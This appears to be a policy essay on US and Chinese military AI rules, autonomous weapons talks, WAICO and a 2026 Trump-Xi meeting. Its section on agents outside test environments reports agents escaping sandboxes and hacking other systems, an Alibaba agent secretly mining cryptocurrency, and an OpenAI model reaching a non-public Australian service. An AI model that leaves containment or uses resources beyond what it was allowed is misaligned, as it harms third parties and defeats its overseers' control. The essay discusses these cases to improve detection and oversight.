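The main American text is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, from 2012. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision kept this definition. The revised directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Pentagon's summary.

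"Appropriate" is a flexible word. Many warships carry an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because no sailor could react quickly enough. The crew uses its judgement when it switches the gun on, but hardly at all when the gun fires. Most people would accept this for a gun defending a ship at sea, but the same word could cover a drone looking for people in a town. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

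Other Western standards are only a little firmer. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, compares the American wording with the British "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The British defence ministry also uses "meaningful human control", which many campaigners prefer. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) raises a more basic complaint, that nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

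Trump ordered another revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and requires a review every year. Fudan University reads this as leaving the United States room to adjust its rules on human oversight. The memorandum is mostly meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI, although it accuses America's competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight.

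The memorandum also shows that the administration wants control to rest with the military chain of command rather than with AI companies. It makes commanders responsible for AI and requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links a similar provision, on ending contracts with uncooperative companies, to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. A general can reasonably want such rules, since a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a weapon in the middle of a war. But if the system starts to misbehave, the engineers who understand it best may be unable to stop it. In China the armed forces answer to the Communist Party, so there too "human control" of a weapon means control by the people at the top of the chain of command.

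China has no published equivalent of the American directive. Its most detailed public position is a working paper from July 2022, written for UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gives the unacceptable kind five features:

1. It is lethal.
2. No human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
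4. It kills indiscriminately.
5. It learns on its own, and its abilities can grow beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five to be banned, as seems to be the intention, the ban would affect almost nothing that an army would want to buy. For example, a drone that picks out tanks by itself after a soldier launches it over a battlefield would be acceptable under the Chinese paper just because the soldier can call it back. The American directive would class the drone as autonomous and require senior officials to review it, but they could approve it.

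Washington and Beijing could therefore each promise human control and still build this drone. On this issue, they are closer to each other than either is to the governments that want a treaty. Officials loosen the wording further when they add qualifications. Bessent, for example, described a reported Trump-Xi understanding on military decisions as covering "major" actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

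### A thousand targets in a day

An officer who approves targets proposed by a computer is a harder case than the drone, because a human decides each time. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

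A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That speed alone doesn't show that human control failed, because the time available to check each target depends on how many people are checking. If a careful check takes half an hour, a thousand checks would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working at every moment of the day. A large military headquarters could manage that. With only five people at work, each target would get about seven minutes. Planners may also have checked many of the targets before the war began.

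One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

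Amodei is probably right about the final decision, but we learn very little from that. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer could have studied it for an hour and still approved the strike, because the information on the screen would have been just as old. The officer needed a second source, such as a recent photograph, and the authority to delay the strike until it arrived. If the reports of "ignored warnings" are accurate, that would be worse, because somebody had the right information and the people approving targets either never saw it or didn't act on it.

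American weapons policy also doesn't fit this case well. Maven doesn't fire anything, so it doesn't clearly count as a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, even if officers approve nearly everything it proposes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This seems sensible, since serious mistakes can happen long before anyone fires.

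Good evidence of control would come from records that armies could easily keep:

- How long each officer spent on each target.
- How many proposals the officers rejected.
- Whether they looked at anything besides the system's own data.
- How they did in exercises with deliberate mistakes.

The exercises are the most useful because a low rejection rate could mean either that the computer is excellent or that the officers approve everything. If trainers hide 20 false targets among 1,000 real ones and the officers approve 18 of the false ones, the computer's quality cannot explain those approvals.

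The Senate committee's draft would help with some of this. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, a way for operators to intervene, and a central collection of failures and near misses. But these would mostly record what the system did, and an investigator would also need to know what the officer did. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would look like. The Pentagon office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

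Washington and Beijing are unlikely to give each other their wartime targeting records, because these would reveal what their spies know. They could more easily share the design of their exercises and a minimum standard, such as requiring an officer to consult a second source before approving a strike on any building where civilians may be. Each would still have to take the other's word that its officers followed the standard in a war.

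### The Geneva decision of 21 November

In November 2026, governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a rulebook. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement and had set 2026 as the deadline for starting the negotiations.

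The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The second ban would bring the behaviour of AI systems into a weapons treaty. It would have more effect than China's list because a weapon could be banned merely for being unpredictable.

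The delegates finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after arguing for hours over a few words. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Experts will work on a text for two years, but the states did not decide whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it less favourably. Campaigners complained of further delay after more than ten years of talks. Both views are fair, since the experts now have a text to produce and a deadline, but any member can still refuse the result.

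The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, while around 100 countries supported them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). Russia disrupted the meeting most, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat. Washington therefore accepted a shorter timetable than it wanted but kept open the question of whether the rules would be binding.

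The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for the experts. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, nine days after the Geneva decision, an internal memo set deadlines for the new command. It should be operating by October 2027, so it will probably have its own doctrine before any rules exist.

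China's position is less clear. Neither Farge nor the Associated Press report on ABC's site names China among the opponents of binding rules, and China evidently did not block the decision. In October a senior Chinese diplomat, Sun Xiaobo, had called at the UN for stronger multilateral arms control, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). But when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, China abstained and the United States voted in favour. China could accept a binding ban and give up very little if the ban defined the weapons by the five features in China's 2022 paper. The experts' definition will therefore matter as much as whether the rules are binding, because a treaty with China's definition might restrain armies less than a voluntary code with Türk's.

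In July, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute urged Washington and Beijing to talk directly about AI in warfare, according to Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*. Direct talks would be easier to arrange than a treaty among 128 states, though the two governments might agree on a definition that suits them both.

### Agents outside the test environment

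Civilian operators can also lose control of an AI agent. Developers test agents on computers they have closed off from the rest of the world. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had escaped from such computers and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

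An agent can do this without wanting freedom. Suppose a developer tells an agent to retrieve a file from a practice server by any method it can find, and someone has accidentally left an internet connection open. The agent finds the connection, comes across a real company's server that resembles the practice one, and breaks in. It has followed its instructions literally, but the company has been hacked, and the developer was not in control of the agent during the break-in.

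Chinese laboratories have had related problems. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers connected with Alibaba, reports that during training an agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the researchers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either. The researchers found out when a firewall raised an alarm, and at first they suspected an ordinary security problem. This case is milder than the American ones because ROME did not attack anyone.

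China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 addresses this danger. A national cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2025 as voluntary guidance. It allows for the possibility that AI could suddenly become much more capable, gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. It recommends that people keep the final decision at important points and have a way to stop a system in an emergency. The framework also applies the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, to the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the danger comes from people misusing an AI that follows their instructions.

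Trump's June memorandum defines "controllability" more modestly, as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A developer who notices an escape and shuts the agent down six hours later has arguably kept control under that definition, but lost it for six hours under Xi's standard that AI must *always* remain under human control. American and Chinese officials could therefore sign the same statement on human control, interpret it differently, and discover the difference only after an accident.

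The memorandum covers how agencies respond to an "AI incident", but its definition of that term leaves another gap. The definition covers lost data and worse system performance, through malfunctions or attacks. An agent that breaks into someone else's hospital may do so without losing data or performing any worse. The memorandum is about national security systems, so it need not settle what the incident channel covers. But if American officials borrow its definition, the most worrying cases might not qualify.

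To show that it controls its agents, a developer should keep logs on a machine that the agents cannot reach, and record when an agent got out, when somebody noticed and when it stopped. Those times would distinguish an agent that triggers an alarm after four minutes and is offline within ten from one that its victim discovers nine days later. The developer should also practise shutting agents down while they are busy, and let outsiders watch. Victims' records would provide a check on the developer's, because the developer might not know everything that an agent touched.

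Counting reported escapes would be misleading. If American companies report ten in a year and Chinese companies report none, the Chinese companies may have better containment, fewer agents or less willingness to admit mistakes. If a government punished every report, companies would soon stop reporting escapes. The two governments would learn more by asking each developer for its detection times and the results of its shutdown drills, including failed ones.

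### A model nobody can recall

Governments have the least control once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a strong model, and 30,000 people download it in the first week. A week later, a researcher finds that a little extra training makes it very good at attacking the control systems of water plants. The Chinese government can order the company to delete the official copy, but it can't delete the 30,000 downloaded copies, many of which are on computers abroad, and anyone who has a copy can share it.

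The government could still warn the water companies, ask large cloud providers to stop running the model and arrest people who used it in an attack. These steps would reduce the damage, but they wouldn't give the government control of the model. It had control only before publication, when it could have asked for another month of tests.

Both governments have nonetheless encouraged companies to publish model weights. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, partly because they could become a global standard. Beijing recommends open source to developing countries. The 2025 Chinese framework does warn that flaws in a published model can spread to products built on it, and that criminals can adapt such a model. But China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in China, so a company that only publishes weights for others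 to download may fall outside them.

"Steering" also means something different to each government. Chinese officials usually have the United Nations in mind, while Kratsios has ruled out global governance. The Trump administration steers AI at home by deciding what the armed forces buy and abroad by controlling chip exports, but it doesn't want other governments to share in the decisions. Both governments could therefore endorse a sentence about keeping AI's development under human control. Beijing might then expect talks about common rules, while Washington might take the sentence as approval of what it already does.

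Promises to "consider" the risks of publication would be weak evidence. A dated safety test, finished before the model came out, would be stronger. An example of a government or a company holding a model back because of such a test would be stronger still, since a review that never stops a release may be a formality. The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI put on their releases in the spring of 2026 show that companies can do this, although the companies, not their government, made that decision.

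Publishing a model's weights does let two governments that distrust each other test each other's models without inspectors or access to a laboratory. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and check whether it will help with an attack on a water plant, and Chinese testers can do the same with an American one. Their results would come too late to recall that model, but they would show how carefully its developer had tested it, and each government could ask the other to explain anything dangerous before the next model came out.

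## Who would write rules that apply worldwide?

Wang asked China and the United States to discuss AI rules that would apply to more than 190 countries. Private talks between the two are hard to reconcile with his own ministry's argument, made since 2023, that all countries should take part. In August 2026, the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, asked for "equal participation, equal decision-making, and equal benefits for all countries" (Sun, 2026, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*).

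China and the United States could still take any agreement they reached to the United Nations, but the US government would have to be willing, and the current one has repeatedly refused to let the UN govern AI.

### China's proposals from 2023 to 2026

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in Beijing in October 2023. Under these principles, countries should respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI abroad, developing countries should have more say, and nobody should use a technological monopoly to cut others off. China also supported discussions within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI.

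A more practical proposal followed in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan, three days after Trump published his own AI plan. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes its 13 points as a road map covering safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. Under the plan, the UN would be the "main channel" for governing AI. Li also proposed the organisation that became WAICO. Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

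At the same Shanghai conference, on 17 July 2026, Xi asked governments to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards more closely, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). This is weaker than a single rulebook, because countries can align their rules and still keep their own. But Sun also quotes Xi as wanting a global framework "at an early date", based on broad consensus.

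Xi used his point about safety to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, which is how Chinese officials usually describe American export controls. The 2023 initiative has a similar passage on monopolies. So if China wrote the first draft of global rules, that draft would very likely limit export controls, and Washington would reject the limit whatever else was in the text.

In the speech, China also offered to open AI centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and to give 30 countries the use of MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Nigeria, Djibouti and Pakistan already had versions adapted to their needs. Governments of countries with deadly floods may find this practical help a better reason to work with China than any principle of governance.

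### What WAICO is, and what it can do

Wang signed WAICO's founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement creates an independent organisation of governments, based in Shanghai, to promote AI cooperation and global AI governance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed that day. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 countries had signed.

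WAICO's membership extends beyond China's closest friends. Its founding members include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan, Vietnam and Kenya. Russia, Iran, Belarus and Cuba also belong. The first 37 members did not include India, Japan, Britain or any European Union country. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* cites a Chinese estimate that those 37 have nearly half the world's land and people. Based on ordinary population figures, their share of the world's people is closer to 40%, and more than four in ten of those people live in China.

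WAICO's two main organs are a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. A small member's influence will depend heavily on the Council's voting rules, which SESEC's summary of the agreement does not include. If decisions need every member's consent, Lesotho could block a Chinese proposal alone, but under majority voting it would need at least 18 allies.

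The organisation appears to have little power. Its priorities, which Xinhua published three days after the signing, are training and other help for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support for the UN. Xinhua called it a platform for exchange and cooperation and said membership would not put "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or stop it from working with others. A member could therefore take the training and still buy American chips. Nothing in these accounts gives the Council the power to inspect a laboratory or order a company to withhold a model.

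The three priorities do not include Ma's guidelines. WAICO has not dropped standards altogether. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body to which Russia belongs, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions. But Chinese officials now present WAICO mainly as a source of practical help, which probably made it easier to join.

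Help can still spread rules. Suppose Kenyan engineers train in Shanghai, and their health ministry then adapts a Chinese open-weight model. The engineers learn the Chinese way of testing the model and recording its faults. When the ministry later writes requirements for other suppliers, they copy the tests they know, and a Chinese method becomes a Kenyan rule without a vote in the Council. SESEC asks whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to Chinese standards in practice. Observers may learn the answer from what WAICO's members buy sooner than from its meetings.

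The agreement was very probably not in force by early November. Signing it shows that a government intends to join, but a treaty like this normally takes effect only after several governments ratify it, often with their legislatures' approval. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to the decision that Xinhua published. Three days later, Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported. Sun was therefore premature in August when he listed WAICO among the things China had "established".

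### Inside or outside the UN?

WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026). This is awkward for the Chinese government, which in 2023 wanted to discuss a new institution within the UN framework. The day after the signing, Wang told the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that WAICO would help the UN play its "primary role" in AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). Guterres seems to have accepted this, as he attended the signing and promised the UN's support.

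Basu, writing two months before the signing, expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. This might work to a limited extent. Thirty-eight countries are only a fifth of the General Assembly, but a group that arrives with an agreed draft has an advantage over 155 governments that have not discussed one. Basu also thought that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing was proposing. The signing has made that judgement out of date, although joining an organisation with so few obligations does not necessarily mean adopting China's views.

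European critics expect something worse than coordination from WAICO. CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, sees it as a parallel institution that competes with rights-based rules and makes state control of information look normal. CEIAS was particularly worried that Serbia, a European country, had signed. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that "human control" of AI in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator. These criticisms fairly describe how China governs AI at home, but they are less convincing as predictions about Brazil or South Africa, which have their own courts and elections and can take Chinese training without copying Chinese censorship.

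China's own security policy may be a bigger problem for WAICO. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' models. WAICO promises to encourage open source, so if Beijing restricted downloads, China would no longer offer part of what members had joined for.

### The UN's own panel and dialogue

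The UN's work on AI governance began with a complaint that many countries were being left out. In September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven rich countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries took part in none. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but decided not to propose an AI agency yet.

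The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, not as government delegates. They assess the evidence each year without telling governments what to do, much as the UN's climate panel does. The dialogue brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss policy. Neither covers military AI.

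The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Under the resolution, it ends in a summary by its two chairs, which governments do not negotiate line by line, so the meeting could not have adopted a rule even if everyone present had wanted one. Its scientific basis was the panel's preliminary report, which set out to weigh the evidence without leaning towards optimism or pessimism. The report found that the possible benefits are enormous if countries introduce AI thoughtfully.

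This is a modest result for two years of diplomacy, but the dialogue meets again in New York in 2027, and its chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance before a wider UN review of digital policy. If Beijing and Washington did agree on something, that review would be the obvious place to present it to other countries.

China praises both bodies. The United States let the August 2025 resolution pass without a vote but then opposed the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers. Such strong opposition to a group of scientists who cannot give orders suggests that Washington would resist anything more ambitious.

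### What the United States has said

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports cooperation on AI among "likeminded" countries and directs American officials to argue in diplomatic and standards bodies for approaches that encourage innovation and reflect American values. But it says too many international efforts have produced "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. One of its headings is about countering Chinese influence in these bodies. Wang was therefore asking the United States to write rules with China after the Trump administration had set out to reduce China's influence on them.

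Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was blunter, telling the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later he applied the same policy to China, warning that the new AI dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

On 19 November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Trump seemed to object to strong rules no matter who made them, whereas Kratsios had objected to who would make the rules. A Chinese negotiator could try to meet Kratsios's objection by keeping the UN out of the talks, but that wouldn't address Trump's objection.

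Trump was willing to involve an international body in one case, biological weapons, which almost every country had already banned. In the same week as Kratsios's speech in 2025, he told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part.

The administration also wants to gain influence abroad by selling American AI. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Basu reports, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the world should use American AI from the chips up. Buyers of American systems tend to adopt American tests and habits with them, just as the Kenyan engineers would adopt Chinese ones. But Washington has weakened its other means of influence. It has cut the State Department's digital diplomacy staff and left several international groups that work on these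 questions, so it can no longer counter Chinese influence in their meetings.

### Four different things called "rules"

Wang asked for "rules and standards" without saying which kind. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026), in *Moving beyond competition*, recommend approaching international AI policy one domain at a time, and it helps to divide the rules in a similar way. Labels on AI-generated video show the difference:

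- A technical standard describes the label, so that any phone can read it.
- A shared testing method measures how often the label survives when somebody compresses or crops the video.
- A political principle declares that people should be able to tell real video from fake.
- A binding law fines a company that removes the label.

Chinese and American experts already write technical standards for AI together, through the main international committee for AI standards. The committee belongs to two bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and an American institute runs its secretariat. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Smaller countries also vote, and neither China nor the United States has a veto.

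The standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them, which is partly why Washington finds them acceptable. China's 2025 action plan relies on the same standards bodies, so the two governments' positions already overlap on this point.

China and the United States still compete over standards, including those for labeling AI-generated content. China has required such labels since September 2025 and has its own national standard for them. An industry group that includes Adobe and Microsoft has developed another format. A video made with a Chinese app may therefore carry a label that American software ignores. Agreeing on how to read each other's labels would be tedious, but it would create a global rule of the sort Wang described without requiring either president to give up anything important.

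A shared testing method matters because small differences in a test can greatly change its result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a practice network on each independent attempt. An American tester who allows one attempt would report a 5% success rate, while a Chinese tester who allows 50 would find that the model gets in at least once about 92% of the time. They could disagree about whether the model is dangerous even though they measured the same ability. If they agreed beforehand on the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and what counts as a success, they could compare results.

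The two governments' stated positions on testing are close. Li's plan asked for systems to test AI risks, and Trump's directs American officials to evaluate frontier models, including those from rival countries, for national security risks. But the United States helped found an international network of government testing institutes in 2024 without China, and American officials test Chinese models partly to show that they are worse. The two governments would also have to share methods without sharing the most dangerous test questions, since a good set of questions about making a pathogen could help someone learn to make one. Testing is still probably the most useful place for them to start, and the AI dialogue is broad enough to include it, though Washington would have to avoid calling it governance.

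China and the United States have agreed on political principles for AI several times. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain in November 2023. The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024, and a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, also by consensus, that July. In February 2025 China signed the Paris AI summit's declaration and the United States refused, but both endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi a year later.

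They could therefore agree on principles again fairly quickly. But, as with human control, each government can sign the same text without changing what it does. Another declaration would be useful mainly if it defined an AI incident, because the incident channel still needs that definition.

China and the United States have each signed a binding AI treaty without the other. In September 2024 the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, as Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed* reported. China did not sign, and neither did Russia or many other large Asian countries. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers how governments and companies should use AI, while WAICO's agreement, which China signed, mostly sets up an organisation. Trump has since reversed Biden's AI policy.

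A general AI treaty between China and the United States is not realistic. Trump opposes strong regulation, and the US Senate would have to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority. China's position is closer to the American one than it sounds. Sun asks for "universally accepted international rules", but WAICO's members have been assured that it won't constrain them unnecessarily, and Beijing, which stresses sovereignty, would find it very hard to accept foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories. Neither government has offered to let an outside body stop one of its own companies from training a model. A narrow law on weapons has a better chance, because both countries already accept binding treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

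### Could two countries write rules for everyone?

Guterres made the standard objection at the Shanghai conference when he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The objection applies equally to talks between the United States and China, though he was there to welcome a Chinese organisation and his hosts presumably heard it as a criticism of the United States.

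The two powers would also choose the subjects. They would probably begin with cyberattacks and runaway agents, which they both fear. A government in Senegal might care more about whether a medical chatbot understands Wolof, or what happens when a foreign company doubles its prices. A sensible safety rule could hurt smaller countries too. If every new model had to pass a test costing $2 million (an invented figure), Google and Alibaba could easily pay, but a start-up in Nairobi might have to close. The negotiators could cause this without meaning to protect Google and Alibaba from competition, because no one from Nairobi would be there to object.

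The reply is that rules without China and the United States, the two main developers, would cover very little of the AI development that matters. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, China had no duty to cut its emissions, and the United States never ratified the agreement. They were the world's two largest emitters, and global emissions kept rising. WAICO has a similar gap, since China is its only member whose companies build models near the frontier. Even a good rule on testing, if its Council adopted one, would not bind any American developer.

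This reply is a strong reason to include the two powers, but it doesn't justify leaving everyone else out. Other governments also have some power, because companies want access to their customers. The EU applies its AI law to American companies that sell there. WAICO's members, which have over three billion people between them, could in principle do the same together, though they joined an organisation that promised not to interfere with them.

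Rival powers have written worldwide rules before. In August 1967, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a nuclear non-proliferation treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons objected and won some changes, including a firmer right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The UN General Assembly endorsed the revised treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. About 190 countries eventually joined, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than many people feared at the time.

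Wang's proposal could follow the same order as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with two countries writing a draft and the rest amending it. But that treaty reflected the drafters' wishes much more than those of the smaller countries. The smaller countries gave up nuclear weapons, and almost 60 years later the nuclear powers still have theirs. China was especially scornful of the treaty at the time, calling it a plot by the two superpowers to keep their monopoly, and refused to join until 1992.

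## What did the two governments do in November 2026?

On 10 November, 18 days after Wang's remarks in Xiong'an, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the AI dialogue than either government had published in September. Over the next ten days, the US government made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips, and Trump and Xi met for the third time that year. Bessent then announced that the two presidents had reached an understanding about AI in war.

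### Bessent's speech in New York

Bessent was speaking at the 60th-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private group that promotes ties between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes his prepared text. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent expected three things from it:

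- an exchange of "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release
- a similar exchange on keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology"
- a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

Only the incident channel had been in the September texts. The exchange on testing is probably the most useful addition, since officials can share methods without revealing how any model performed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also thinks cooperation might start with non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He warns that distrust could hinder even that.

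These were American expectations, however. As EconoTimes pointed out, China's public summary did not list testing or human authority as subjects for the dialogue.

Bessent also warned that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries, and said their interests and approaches would not always coincide. His aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple", meaning to depend less on China without ending trade with it. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said the presidents agreed on a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". China's September list had also included respect, so the two governments still did not describe their relationship in the same words.

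Xinhua's account of the dinner, Shi and Liu (2026), *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, includes the dialogue's purpose and Bessent's praise for the presidents' friendship. It leaves out the exchange on testing, the incident channel and the warning, so his remarks seem friendlier than they were.

A week after the speech, nobody had explained publicly who would staff the incident channel or how serious an incident had to be to qualify. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes cites, argues that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. OpenAI had recently disclosed an incident that the channel might have covered. In June, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian service for health-insurance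 statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Bessent wanted each government to report serious incidents involving its own models, so Washington might have had to warn Beijing about this one, even though the computers were Australian. Nobody was hurt, however, so the incident might not have qualified if "serious" requires harm to people.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

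Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

China published a full readout the same day, available in English as the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xi's remarks on AI take up one sentence, in which he said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, prevent AI's "security risks" and make sure that AI is always under human control. Xinhua's shorter English version has "safety risks" instead. The Chinese word, *anquan*, can mean either security or safety, so Xi could have meant hackers, runaway agents or both.

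Xi asked for neither the joint development of AI nor the worldwide rules that Wang had called for in October, although Wang was in the room. Xi and Trump also had to cover Taiwan, trade, drugs and illegal migration in the same hour, which left little time for AI, so the omission does not show that Beijing had dropped Wang's ideas. But Xi evidently did not consider them the most important points about AI to raise with Trump, or at least Chinese officials did not consider them the most important to publish.

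In the Chinese readout, Trump comes closest to Wang's position, saying the two countries should cooperate more in "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields". Xinhua's Chinese text uses *chaoji zhineng* (super intelligence) in Trump's remarks and the ordinary term for AI in Xi's. Chinese officials were apparently willing to quote the American name but not to use it themselves, which is a further reason to doubt Trump's claim that Xi had adopted it.

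The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The readout contains no deadline for the plan and no list of subjects, so it is unclear whether the plan will cover AI.

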